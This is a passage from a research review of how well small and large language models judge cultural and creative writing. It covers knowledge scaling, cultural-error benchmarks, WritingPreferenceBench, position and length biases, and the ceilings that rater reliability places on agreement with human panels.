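P is the number of parameters in billions, S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and σ is again the logistic function. Size alone explains 42% of the variation in quality, and the topic's frequency explains a further 18%. Larger models also recalled less-cited papers. The median paper recalled correctly had 2,419 citations for the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 and 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version. The largest model in the study, with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 on climate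 change but only 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, a topic with 32 works.

Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested 93 open models on questions about increasingly obscure facts, such as when a museum opened or what a little-known computer scientist works on. Each tenfold increase in parameters raised the score by about 16 percentage points, which implies a gap of about 29 points between a model with 1 billion parameters and one with 70 billion. The test's design explains part of this tight relation, because Li sorted the questions by which of six reference models could answer them and dropped any that a smaller model got right and a larger one got wrong.

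The same study found that newer models hold no more of these facts than older models of the same size. At a fixed size, scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, rose by about 2 points a month, while scores on Li's questions rose by about a tenth of a point a month, too little to distinguish from zero. Developers have found ways to improve how well small models reason, but apparently not how many facts they hold.

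Adding storage to a small model helps. *Pretraining with hierarchical memories* (2025) froze a model with 160 million parameters and trained a separate memory bank of about 4.6 billion, from which the model fetched about 18 million at a time. The model's average score on tests of specific knowledge rose by 5.1 points. Because its original parameters were frozen, the improvement must have come from the memory.

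Most of these measurements concern names, dates and references, and taste involves more than that. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) does list cultural knowledge among the rare kinds of knowledge on which models keep failing as they grow. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that in OLMo, an open model, how often a fact appears in the training data strongly predicts recall across languages. Li's results suggest that models don't learn all the facts about a famous subject equally well. For the most prominent places and institutions, models gave the right name 73% of the time but the right founding year only 47% of the time, presumably because most mentions leave the year out. Customs that people rarely spell out should be harder still, but this is an inference from results about facts.

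### Size, amount of data and diversity of data

In the argument for size, knowledge comes from the "scale and diversity" of pretraining, a phrase that covers the number of parameters, the amount of text and the variety of that text. Large models usually have more of all three. If the members of a model family learned from the same text, a gap between a small and a large member would point to the number of parameters as the cause.

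It is hard to be sure that families meet this condition. Gu and colleagues write only that models within each of the Llama-2, Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2 families "likely" had similar data mixtures. A developer could also train the small models on less text, or partly on a large model's outputs. Still, the evidence from families favours capacity. In Smith and colleagues' results, size and topic frequency explain 60% of the variation across families and 74% to 94% within single families, although each family has only three to six models. In Gu and colleagues' three families, the popularity a fact needs before a model recalls it also falls as the models grow.

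The amount of training text matters separately from model size. *LongTail-Swap* (2025) compared models of a fixed size trained on 10 million and 100 million words. The models trained on more text handled rare words better, even words that occurred equally often in both collections. A likely explanation is that a better general grasp of the language lets a model learn more from each example. Both collections are tiny by current standards, so these models may have had unused capacity. By contrast, the 70-million-parameter model in Gu and colleagues' experiment gained almost nothing from a sixteenfold increase in training on the same mixture.

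Adding variety to the training data can reduce how much a small model learns. Gu and colleagues trained a 410-million-parameter model on web text mixed with biographies of 1.28 million fictional people, and it recalled almost none of them. When they kept only 56% of the biographies, so that each appeared more often, accuracy rose to about 40%. When they kept 62.5%, it fell back to near zero. The model learned a biography only if it made up a large enough share of the training data, and the wider selection left them all below that threshold. The effect may be weaker for web text from many cultures, which is far less uniform than artificial biographies. Still, a developer who adds more cultures to a small model's training without increasing the share of training given to cultural material could end up with a model that knows less about each.

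Small models can learn a chosen subject through the same mechanism. When Gu and colleagues added short summaries of real Wikipedia biographies to the training mix, a 410-million-parameter model learned up to 20 times as many facts, with little loss of general ability. A small judge could probably learn one country's customs this way more easily than every country's.

Phi-4's developers trained it largely on synthetic text written by other models. In SLMJury it led the small judges on checkable tasks but not on conversations, as one would expect if subjective judging needed varied human text. But Phi-4-Reasoning, which starts from the same pretrained model, came first on those conversations. The diversity of the pretraining data therefore can't explain the difference between the two, and a 14-billion-parameter model was able to lead on that task despite narrow pretraining data. A proper test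 would pretrain models of one size on equal amounts of text from narrower and wider sources, then compare them as judges.

### Testing judges on cultural errors

*JuICE* contains 1,050 answers to requests for stories, creative ideas and practical advice, concerning the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh. Two native speakers and two large models marked the cultural and linguistic errors in each answer. Native speakers then checked the marks, and the researchers kept an error only if every human validator agreed. This left 7,470 errors. Judge models had to find the same passages, and the main measure, F1, combines two rates:

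F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the judge's marks that match a real error, and recall is the share of real errors that the judge finds. A judge that marks everything has high recall but low precision.

| Judge | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E2B, about 2 billion effective parameters | 0.27 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Gemma 4 E4B, about 4 billion effective parameters | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
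| Gemma 4, 31 billion | 0.59 | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 0.19 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Qwen3, 30 billion | 0.21 | 0.43 | 0.28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, size unpublished | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.51 |

The Gemma results seem to strongly support the idea that size helps, but the Qwen3 results do not. The 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 3 billion parameters for each word. Li found that total parameters matter more for factual recall than the number in use, so this model should hold far more facts than the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3, yet it was hardly better at finding cultural errors. The 31-billion-parameter Gemma uses all its parameters at once, and its advantage may come from better reading as much as from more knowledge. The evidence for this is only suggestive, since there is just one comparison in each model family.

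The researchers also divided the errors into "thin" ones, such as wrong facts and bad grammar, and "thick" ones, which depend on connotation, context or something missing. Thick errors made up 46.5% of those that native speakers found, but only 24% of those found by GPT-5.1, one of two models that proposed some of the errors in the collection. The collection may therefore favour judges that resemble those two models. The six best judges caught between 38% and 69% of factual errors about a culture, and between 19% and 31% of answers that left out essential cultural context. No judge caught more than 48% of the errors that people had found themselves.

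Fact-checking is a poor substitute for this kind of judgement. The researchers extracted factual claims from the answers and checked them against Wikipedia or a web search, which gave F1 scores of only 0.20 and 0.12. An answer can seem wrong to a reader even when its facts are correct. One answer described *han*, a Korean idea of collective grief and sorrow, as part of a funeral. The search confirmed the term and its rough meaning, but Korean readers objected because the feeling is much broader than mourning the dead.

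Models also hold some cultural knowledge that they use only when prompted. When the 31-billion-parameter Gemma was given definitions and examples of the error types, its recall rose by 6.8 points for thick errors and 4.5 for thin ones. It also raised more false alarms, so its F1 improved by only 0.01. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, recall of thick cultural errors rose by 12 points, while F1 fell slightly.

A 2024 study, *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model*, found a similar gap between having knowledge and applying it. A Korean annotator added false information to 54 good answers, and reviewers confirmed that they could see every error. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each detected only 9 errors when scoring one answer at a time. When given the original answer beside the altered one, GPT-4o identified 26 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet identified 32. The models therefore had much of the required knowledge, and the comparison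 showed which passages to check. Both models are now old, and newer ones may well detect more.

*CLIN* tests how well models rate quality rather than how well they find errors. Five native speakers rated 200 short Persian texts, half written by people and half by GPT-3.5, and seven judge models rated them on the same scales. On the texts by people, the judges' average correlation with the human ratings was 0.40 for originality, 0.20 for emotion and 0.07 for attractiveness. Disagreement among the raters doesn't explain the drop from originality to attractiveness, because the reliability of their average rating was 0.40 for both (1 is perfect). In principle, a judge could reach a correlation of about 0.63, the square root of 0.40, with ratings that reliable.

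This pattern fits poorly with the view that missing cultural knowledge is the main problem. Of the six qualities, originality most obviously requires such knowledge, because its scale depends on whether a Persian reader would recognise a phrase as a cliché, yet the judges did best on it. Their failure on attractiveness, which the scale defines as harmony between words, rhythm, imagery and tone, could come from a weak sense of Persian style or from something else. *CLIN* cannot separate these explanations, and it did not compare small and large judges from the same model family.

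### Whether more knowledge improves agreement

The 2024 Korean study comes closest to testing the link between knowledge and agreement. It had 20 judge models assess answers to 90 handwritten requests, mostly about Korean culture, and compared their verdicts with those of Korean annotators. Larger judges did better within the Llama 3.1 family, but the gain depended on the task. The 8-billion-parameter model picked the better of a good and a bad answer 82% of the time, and the 405-billion-parameter model did so 87% of the time. The small model's scores were close to the annotators' 30% of the time, no better than chance, compared with 59% for the large model. The small model could usually identify the better answer but could not reliably score how good it was, which is a failure of calibration more than of knowledge.

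To find what else predicts good judging, the researchers combined the models' results on several Korean tests into one measure of Korean ability and adjusted it for model size. The adjusted measure had almost no relation to agreement with the annotators. Skill at judging English answers, adjusted in the same way, did predict agreement. The evidence is thin because it rests on about 20 models and the Korean tests included arithmetic as well as culture. But if a judge mainly needed knowledge of Korea, some relation should have appeared.

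FsfairX-RM-8B, an 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on English preferences, picked the answer Koreans rated higher in 90% of ordinary pairs, slightly more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The answers in those pairs differed widely in quality. When one answer contained a planted false statement about Korea, the model preferred the true answer only 39% of the time.

Models adapted to a region haven't done better either. In *JuICE*, EXAONE 4.5, a 33-billion-parameter model from a Korean company, reached an F1 of 0.24 on Korean answers, and the 31-billion-parameter Gemma reached 0.40. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model adapted for South-East Asia scored 0.26 on Indonesian answers, the same as the ordinary 30-billion-parameter Qwen3. These models differ in more than their knowledge of the region, so the comparison shows only that regional training was not enough to make them good judges.

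The results on helpfulness also suggest that a lack of rare knowledge is unlikely to be what limits small judges on everyday requests. If Li's relation holds for the judges that Cao and colleagues compared, going from 4 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters should raise recall of obscure facts by about 45 points, yet it hardly raised agreement with people on HelpSteer2 or in the chat arenas. Newer small judges agree with people more than older ones of similar size, although Li found no growth in the number of facts they hold. Rare knowledge may matter more for judging fiction, since the gap between small and large judges appears wider there.

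None of these studies tested whether giving a judge more cultural knowledge, with everything else unchanged, makes it agree better with people. Researchers could test this by adapting the frozen model with a separate memory bank. They could attach a bank trained on Indonesian writing to a small judge and an equally large bank trained on unrelated text to a copy of that judge, then have both rate stories that Indonesian readers had already rated.

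## What judges respond to when both answers are correct

Even a judge with gaps in its cultural knowledge has to choose. If one answer contains a mistake that the judge can recognise, the choice is easy. If both answers are correct and about equally long, the verdict depends on what else the judge responds to, which can be sketched as a weighted sum:

preference for A over B = w_e E + w_s S + w_q Q

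E is answer A's lead in correctness, S is its lead in surface features such as polish or amount of detail, and Q is its lead in the qualities readers care about. When both answers are correct, E is zero. A judge that is poor at recognizing those qualities gives Q a small weight, w_q, so its choice depends mostly on S. Its accuracy then depends on whether readers prefer the same surface features. A judge that chooses by position in the prompt will be right half the time. One that favors ornate prose will do better than that if readers favor it too, and worse if they don't. Accuracy well below 50% is therefore a sign that the judge has a consistent preference readers don't share.

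### WritingPreferenceBench

The 1,800 pairs in *Beyond Correctness* form a benchmark called WritingPreferenceBench, designed to remove the influence of errors. Two writing instructors outlined tasks in 51 categories, from poems and fantasy stories to slogans and meeting minutes, and Gemini 2.5 Pro expanded the outlines into full requests. One request is for a poem about a grandmother's broken refrigerator, now used as a storage cabinet, with faded stickers on its door. Twenty language models each wrote five answers to every request, and an automatic screen removed about 15% of the answers for bad grammar, factual errors or ignoring the request.

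After eight hours of training, eleven annotators, four for English and seven for Chinese, scored the answers from 0 to 3. They gave a 3 to answers good enough to publish, a 2 to competent but predictable ones and a 1 to formulaic ones. A pair entered the benchmark if at least two of three annotators favoured the same answer, the scores differed by at least a point and the lengths were not too far apart. This gave 1,200 English pairs and 600 Chinese ones.

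The paper tested 21 models: 14 untrained judges, four reward models that output only a score, and three that write out their reasoning first. The table shows the pairwise accuracy of nine of them.

| Judge | Kind | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao-1.5-Pro | Untrained | 68.7% | 62.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Untrained | 65.7% | 62.7% |
| Claude 4 Opus, with thinking | Untrained | 61.0% | 56.0% |
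| OpenAI o3, high effort | Untrained | 48.1% | 42.0% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | Score only | 62.6% | 55.6% |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | Score only | 53.1% | 52.0% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B | Reasons first | 56.8% | 50.3% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B | Reasons first | 62.5% | 62.6% |
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B | Reasons first | 81.8% | 73.3% |

The individual results differ from chance, although the paper calls the averages of 53.9% for untrained judges and 52.7% for score-only reward models indistinguishable from it. With 1,200 pairs, the standard error is about 1.4 points, so Doubao-1.5-Pro and RM-Mistral-7B clearly agree with the annotators more often than chance. On the Chinese pairs, o3 scored about four standard errors below chance. The low average for untrained judges combines some that agree moderately with people and some that disagree more often than they agree.

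The pattern is clearer in the results by genre. On Chinese promotional writing, which includes slogans, advertisements and social media posts, all 14 untrained judges scored below 50% and averaged about 38%. On Chinese fiction, all 14 scored above 50% and averaged about 66%. Each genre has more than 100 pairs, so luck is unlikely to explain these results. The judges seem to share preferences in promotional writing that are nearly opposite to the annotators', although the paper does not identify which features they favored.

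The largest swings in the paper are less reliable because they come from few pairs. AceMath-7B, a reward model for mathematics, scored 18.2% on Chinese poetry, but the percentages in that column fit only 11 pairs, so it was right on two. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 80.0% on English poetry (about 25 pairs) and 34.8% on English scripts (about 23). Thirteen of the 14 untrained judges scored below 50% on English scripts, and 13 of 14 scored above 50% on Chinese ones. A general weakness at judging scripts would show up in both languages, so a few unusual pairs are the likelier cause.

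### How far its conclusions hold

The paper describes the benchmark's answers as matched for length, but the preferred English answers average 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840. The preferred answers also vary far more in length, with a standard deviation of 1,802 words against 593. Some very long answers account for much of the gap in averages, since the medians are closer, at 962 and 792 words. A judge that favors longer answers could still score higher on this benchmark.

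Some answers also still have visible faults. Under the annotators' scoring guide, a score of 1 covers answers that are in the wrong language, follow a rigid template or have awkward word choices. The median rejected Chinese answer scored 1, so many Chinese pairs contain one good text and one with obvious problems. Untrained judges should have found these pairs easier than the English ones, but they did slightly worse on them.

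The paper also concludes that reward models with 27 billion parameters are no better than those with 8 billion. Only the Chinese results can support this, because of the probable copying error in the English ones. In Chinese, the 27-billion-parameter Skywork-Gemma scored 51.2% and the 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Llama 52.0%, but the two have different base models. In the benchmark's closest comparison of sizes, the larger model did better. The 14-billion-parameter RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen scored about 6 points higher than the 7-billion-parameter version in English and 12 points higher in Chinese.

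In Chinese, the larger of these two models varied more across genres than the smaller one, with a standard deviation of 13.2 points compared with 9.8. The larger model was steadier according to the paper, but that claim compares the smaller model's deviation in Chinese (9.8) with the larger model's in English (5.5).

The advantage of reasoning reward models comes mostly from RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B. The other two average 58.0% across both languages, a point less than RM-Mistral-7B, which writes no reasoning. The winner's own score is also in some doubt. The paper's text gives 64.5% as the best Chinese result for a reasoning reward model, but its table gives 73.3%. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested the same model on WritingPreferenceBench and got only 59.8%, which is 22 points below its published English score and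 more than 13 below its Chinese one. The best judge in that comparison, an 8-billion-parameter model that writes its own marking criteria first, reached 63.2%. If these figures are closer to the truth, small reward models score in the same range as the best untrained judges, and no kind of judge is clearly better than the others.

### Newer and larger judges on the same pairs

Most of the untrained judges in *Beyond Correctness* date from 2025. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested newer ones on 263 of the pairs, as part of the LongJudgeBench collection. They showed every pair in both orders, averaged the two results and counted how often reversing the order changed a judge's choice.

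These figures make it possible to separate the effect of position from the effect of taste. If a judge always picks the same position for some pair, it is right in one order and wrong in the other, so the pair contributes an accuracy of exactly 50%. When a share s of the pairs behaves this way, and the judge's accuracy on the remaining pairs is a,

overall accuracy = ½s + (1 − s)a

The last column of the table solves this for a. It ignores ties and failed verdicts, which the published figures do not separate.

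| Judge | Accuracy | Choice changed with order | Accuracy on remaining pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, with thinking | 63.9% | 21.3% | 68% |
| Qwen3-32B, without thinking | 61.6% | 16.0% | 64% |
| GLM-5.1 | 59.1% | 17.9% | 61% |
| Qwen3-Max | 58.8% | 43.0% | 65% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 58.4% | 62.0% | 72% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 55.9% | 10.6% | 57% |
| GPT-5.2 | 52.7% | 46.0% | 55% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 51.1% | 78.7% | 55% |

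Large judges have the same problem. A 32-billion-parameter model, one of the smaller judges in the comparison, scored best, and GPT-5.2 hardly beat guessing. With 263 pairs, the standard error is about 3 points, so the order of the middle rows means little, but every judge clearly falls short of good agreement. Stronger models released since then may do better.

DeepSeek-V4-Flash chose by position on most pairs. On the rest, which were only about 100 pairs and probably the easier ones, its choices matched the annotators' 72% of the time. Kimi-K2.6 was the least affected by order, but its stable choices matched the annotators' only 57% of the time. Showing each pair in both orders reveals position bias, but not whether a judge's consistent choices match the annotators'.

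Written criteria also did little to help the judges. GPT-5.2 gained 4.6 points, while the other seven stayed level or lost up to 1.3. Criteria helped more on research reports from another part of LongJudgeBench, where they raised average accuracy from 55% to 71%. A judge can follow criteria to check a report's coverage and depth, but a judge told to reward originality still has to recognise it.

### Polish and elaboration

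If judges fall back on surface features, elaboration is probably one of them, because detail is easy to detect. Chen and colleagues describe a user who wanted to simulate an external electric field around a catalyst when the molecule's orientation was uncertain. The answer was about 12,000 tokens long (tokens are the words and word fragments that models process). It covered the software's syntax and general background at length but gave only a few sentences to the orientation problem. Qwen3-Max scored it 9.26, and people scored it 5.87.

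Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, looked for a similar effect in fiction. They took 100 human-written short stories from a collection of Reddit writing and had five recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, write 20 stories each. A panel of 115 readers rated the stories from 1 to 5 on 11 dimensions without knowing who had written them. The judge was Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters, which rated each dimension in a separate prompt so that one score would not influence the next.

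| Dimension | Readers: human stories | Readers: AI stories | Judge: human stories | Judge: AI stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |
| Originality | 3.13 | 3.18 | 4.68 | 5.00 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Elaboration | 3.17 | 3.54 | 4.86 | 5.00 |
| Authenticity | 3.27 | 3.50 | 4.42 | 4.97 |

Readers rated the two sets similarly, with significant differences only in elaboration and authenticity, both in favour of the AI stories. The judge rated the AI stories higher on all 11 dimensions and gave every one of them the maximum score of 5 on six, including creativity and originality. The judge, a Llama model, seems to have been responding to a style that current models share. It was not simply favouring its own output, because none of the five models that wrote the stories was a Llama model.

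On the human stories, where the judge's scores varied more, Tutone and colleagues measured the judge's agreement with readers using Kendall's τ, which compares stories two at a time. τ is 1 if the judge and the readers order every pair the same way, and 0 if they agree as often as they disagree. It was 0.31 for elaboration, 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise. Ignoring ties, a τ of 0.23 means they ordered a little over 60% of pairs the same way.

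The judge's creativity ratings also appear to track different qualities from readers' ratings. Readers' ratings correlated most strongly with novelty, originality, surprise, value, effectiveness and authenticity, while the judge's correlated most strongly with elaboration and were unrelated to surprise. This is consistent with the idea that a judge relies on an easily detected quality when the intended one is hard to recognise, although a correlation can't show that elaboration caused the high scores.

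The size of the gap is uncertain for three reasons. Each story had only about 2.2 human ratings, which is too few for a stable average and lowers the agreement any judge could reach. A judge that gives nearly every story a 5 also does little to rank them. Finally, 91% of the readers were native Italian speakers, and the site offered the stories in both English and Italian. Gemini 3 Pro translated the human stories into Italian, while the AI writers translated their own. Readers who chose Italian therefore saw the human stories in a model's prose, which may have hidden differences that were visible in English.

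Judges sometimes score human writing above writing by models. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation*, had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rate 150 plots by people and 150 by language models. They labelled all the human plots creative and all the others uncreative, a crude assumption. They then treated the judge as rating a plot creative only if it scored at least 4 out of 5 for both logic and originality. Only three of the 300 plots did, all by people, so accuracy was 51%. But the human plots had a higher average score, at 2.69 against 2.02. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, the judge would score a random human plot above a random AI plot about 76% of the time. The scores reflected much of the difference between the two groups but were too low for the threshold, which is a fault of calibration.

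Llama 3.3 was too generous, and Claude was too strict. The two studies also used different kinds of text. Lu and colleagues used plots from older models, whose stock phrases, such as "takes a turn when", may have been easier to spot.

### Predictability

Another surface feature is familiarity. Post-training, the phase that turns a pretrained model into an assistant, makes a model's writing more predictable. If it also made the model prefer predictable writing, judges would give higher scores to the clichés that models produce. In the study by Tutone and colleagues, the judge did give lower originality scores to stories that were harder for it to predict.

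*Is the Judge Its Twin?* tested the idea by following two families of 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, through each stage of post-training. Every stage wrote short stories and also judged pairs of stories by the other family. The main analysis fits this equation to each judge's choices:

p = a + b × (surprise of A − surprise of B) + c × (log length of A − log length of B)

Here p is the probability that the judge picks story A, and surprise is the average surprise per token under a language model. A negative b means that the judge prefers the more predictable of two stories of the same length.

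Post-training made the models write more predictable stories, as expected, but barely changed which stories they preferred as judges. Measured by a base model from another family, OLMo-2's stories were 7 to 9% less surprising after post-training, and Zephyr's were 24 to 25% less surprising. In judging, OLMo-2's b moved slightly toward predictable stories, from −0.057 before post-training to −0.069 at the end, while Zephyr's moved away from them, from +0.024 to +0.076. No judge's preference for the more predictable story grew by as much as one percentage point on an average pair. The experiment used only ten writing prompts, so a larger shift is possible, but the upper bound is about 5 points even for pairs that differ widely in predictability.

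Post-training did strengthen other biases. When asked which story was more creative, both model families became more likely to pick the longer story and to be swayed by the order of the stories. They also became worse at rejecting scrambled text when asked this question. Before post-training, the OLMo-2 and Zephyr judges preferred a story to a copy with its words in random order in 95% and 88% of pairs, respectively. After the first stage of post-training, OLMo-2 fell to 47%, and Zephyr picked the scrambled copy 87% of the time, apparently because it took "creative" to mean "unusual". All the judges passed this test when asked which text was better, but even then, none reliably noticed when a story answered a different prompt.

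A judge that prefers predictable text could be responding to quality. In a follow-up, the researchers tried to produce less predictable stories of equal quality, and several came out incoherent. In one, a map shows a river, but in the next line the river has been gone for centuries and the question is why the map leaves it out. Without knowing which story was which, the two authors preferred the more predictable one in six of eight pairs.

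Evidence from larger judges also counts against predictability as the main explanation. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) built a judge from several versions of two 70-billion-parameter Llama models and one 397-billion-parameter Qwen model. The judge scored stories on authenticity, empathy, engagement, emotional effect and narrative complexity. For each quality, it used the version that had agreed best with people on 97 older stories. Its scores had a respectable correlation of 0.646 with human ratings of those stories, but the researchers had used the same data to choose the versions.

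The judge then scored 60 pairs of new stories. In each pair, one story came from a reasoning model (GPT-5 or DeepSeek-R1) and the other from a model that does not reason at length before answering (GPT-4o or DeepSeek-V3). The judge gave the reasoning model's story the higher overall score in 59 pairs. Seven student readers gave the reasoning models' stories 55.2% of their votes, and any two readers agreed on only about 54% of judgments.

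Part of this contrast comes from how the two are counted. GPT-5 got 60 to 63% of readers' votes against GPT-4o. A judge that consistently applied this mild preference could pick GPT-5 every time without contradicting the readers. The DeepSeek pairs are stronger evidence that the judge and readers differ. Readers leaned towards the model without long reasoning, giving DeepSeek-R1 only 42.9% of their votes, but the judge picked R1 in 19 of 20 pairs.

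The judge favoured stories that were less predictable to a Llama model and had shorter sentences. Its engagement scores fell as average sentence length rose (r = −0.70), and readers' choices had a similar relation to sentence length (r = −0.59). The judge may therefore have learned a feature that readers do like but applied it too uniformly, including to pairs where it did not predict their preferences. Testing the judge on the older stories would not have revealed this, because those stories differed enough in quality for readers to agree on which were better.

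### Whether written reasoning helps

The two main studies of creative writing point in opposite directions on whether judges choose better when they explain their choices, which might help them look past the surface. The best judge in *Beyond Correctness* reasons before choosing, but in LitBench, training judges to write explanations made them less accurate.

LitBench has the better-controlled comparison. Fein and colleagues trained the same base models on the same stories with and without explanations, so the explanations probably caused the drop. The reward models in *Beyond Correctness* differ in their base models and training as well as in whether they reason. Two of the three reasoning models did no better in English than the best score-only model, although the larger of the two beat it by 7 points in Chinese. The third scored far lower when other researchers ran it.

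However, LitBench tested only one way of teaching judges to reason, which was to have them imitate explanations by GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 itself agreed with Reddit's voters less often than the trained judges did without explanations, so the judges may have learned to give plausible reasons for the wrong choice. Explanations that discussed the plot accompanied correct verdicts 14.8% more often, but most other features had little relation to accuracy. The experiment does not rule out gains from reasoning that a model develops through training on its own verdicts.

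In a cleaner test on the WritingPreferenceBench pairs, Chen and colleagues switched Qwen3-32B's reasoning on and off. With reasoning on, accuracy was 2.3 points higher, which is within the margin of error, and the judge changed its choice with the order of the answers slightly more often. Among the 14 untrained judges in *Beyond Correctness*, reasoning ability had almost no correlation with accuracy (r = 0.08). *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of how well reward models handle varied preferences, found that a reward model that writes out its assessment did worse on writing than on reasoning tasks (62.4% against 65.7%), while a leading score-only model did slightly better on writing (67.7% against 65.9%). The paper suggests that variation in the formatting and phrasing of long texts distracts models that write out their assessments.

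The two benchmarks also differ in what counts as a better text. The annotators in *Beyond Correctness* used written standards to compare texts by language models, such as whether a script's dialogue suits its characters and whether an essay goes beyond generic statements. A judge can consider such standards one at a time, so reasoning might help it reproduce the annotators' verdicts. Reddit's voters upvoted stories by other people that they enjoyed, often for a joke or a twist, and didn't have to give a reason.

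## Whose ratings the judge is measured against

A judge that perfectly applied the written standards of the annotators in *Beyond Correctness* might still often disagree with Reddit's voters. Any figure for agreement with people depends on the human panel, the group whose ratings the judge is compared with, and on how much its members agree with each other.

### Why people disagree

People rate the same story differently for three main reasons. Some skim, get tired or lose track of the scale. Some apply different criteria, so one reader takes "creative" to mean an unusual plot and another fresh phrasing. Others have different tastes. Two readers can agree that a story is full of dark humour, but only one may enjoy it.

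When raters disagree, only the differences caused by carelessness are noise. A careless rater might give a different score the next day, and such errors mostly cancel out in an average. Differences in criteria and taste would recur if the same people rated the same stories again. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), which classifies the sources of disagreement in language datasets, similarly separates random from systematic variation, because a model can learn only the systematic kind. It also lists causes outside the rater, such as ambiguous texts and badly worded tasks.

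An averaged label hides disagreement among readers. If six readers each give a story 3 out of 5, the average is 3. The average is also 3 if three readers give it 5 and the other three give it 1. In the second case, a judge that gives the story a 5 agrees exactly with three readers but is two points away from the label.

### The ceiling on correlation

In the standard model of ratings, each score is the sum of the item's underlying value for the panel and a deviation that belongs to the rater. Let T be the variance of the underlying values across items and E the variance of the deviations. The reliability of a single rating is the share of its variance that comes from the underlying values:

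R₁ = T / (T + E)

This is also the correlation to expect between two raters. If the deviations are independent, averaging k raters divides E by k, so the reliability of the average is

R_k = T / (T + E/k) = kR₁ / (1 + (k − 1)R₁)

A perfect judge would return the underlying value every time. Its covariance with the panel's average is T, and dividing by the two standard deviations gives the highest correlation that any judge can expect:

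ceiling = T / √(T × (T + E/k)) = √R_k

*Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) gives an example in which three experts rated how relevant the content of news summaries was. A single rating had a reliability of 0.453, so the average of all three has a reliability of about 0.71, and the ceiling is about 0.84. The ceiling would be 0.67 with one expert and 0.94 with ten.

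Cumlin (2026), in *Rho-Perfect*, extends the calculation to datasets where the number of ratings or the amount of disagreement varies between items. The square of the ceiling should equal the correlation between two similar panels, so Cumlin tested the method by splitting the raters in half in each of four datasets. For film ratings, the predicted and observed correlations between halves were both 0.73. For one collection of speech recordings, the predicted correlation was 0.26 and the observed one was 0.30. *Bounds on Agreement between Subjective and Objective Measurements* (2026) derives the same kind of ceiling from the variance of the ratings. It points out that a model close to the ceiling has little room to improve, even if its correlation is well below 1.

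The calculation treats every difference between raters as noise. Cumlin's list of noise sources includes individual taste and standards, as well as the time of day and when the rater last ate. A low ceiling therefore doesn't show that a panel was careless. If careful readers split evenly into two groups with opposite tastes, the ceiling for predicting their average rating would be close to zero, but a judge fitted to one reader's taste could still predict that reader's ratings well.

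Matching a perfect judge is also a stricter standard than matching a typical person. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) calculates both limits, measuring the typical person by how well each rater's scores correlate with the average of the others. It warns that a model can exceed either limit by chance in a small sample. In Narayanan's example, one expert's relevance ratings correlated at 0.595 with the average of the other two, and a 32-billion-parameter judge's ratings correlated at 0.594 with the average of all three. The judge did about as well as a single expert but fell far below the perfect judge's limit of 0.84. The comparison slightly favours the judge, because an average of three people's ratings is steadier than an average of two.

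### One set of judges, two panels

Narayanan's main experiment compared the same six Qwen2.5 judges with two human panels. It used SummEval, a collection of 1,600 summaries that 16 systems wrote of 100 news articles. Three experts and five crowdworkers, people hired online for small tasks, rated every summary from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. The judges then rated the same summaries. Each judge's score was an average of the digits 1 to 5, weighted by the probability the model gave to each, so scores did not vary randomly between runs. The table shows correlations averaged over the four qualities.

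| Rater | With the experts | With the crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 0.133 | 0.031 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 0.405 | 0.019 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 0.321 | 0.052 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 0.484 | 0.053 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 0.489 | 0.035 |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 0.550 | 0.039 |
| One panel member, with the rest of the same panel | 0.761 | 0.622 |

Agreement with the experts rises with model size, apart from a dip at 3 billion parameters that Narayanan attributes to prompt sensitivity. At every size, agreement with the crowdworkers stays close to zero. From the crowd ratings alone, a researcher would conclude that size makes no difference, and probably that language models can't judge summaries at all.

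Noise doesn't explain the gap. The experts' average had a reliability of between 0.71 and 0.96, depending on the quality being rated. The crowdworkers' average had a reliability of about 0.83 for every quality, which limits any correlation with it to about 0.91. Weakness in the judges doesn't seem to explain the gap either, because the experts agreed with the crowdworkers no better than the judges did. The experts' average correlated with the crowdworkers' at between 0.006 and 0.072, and the largest judge's scores correlated with it at between 0.025 and 0.073.

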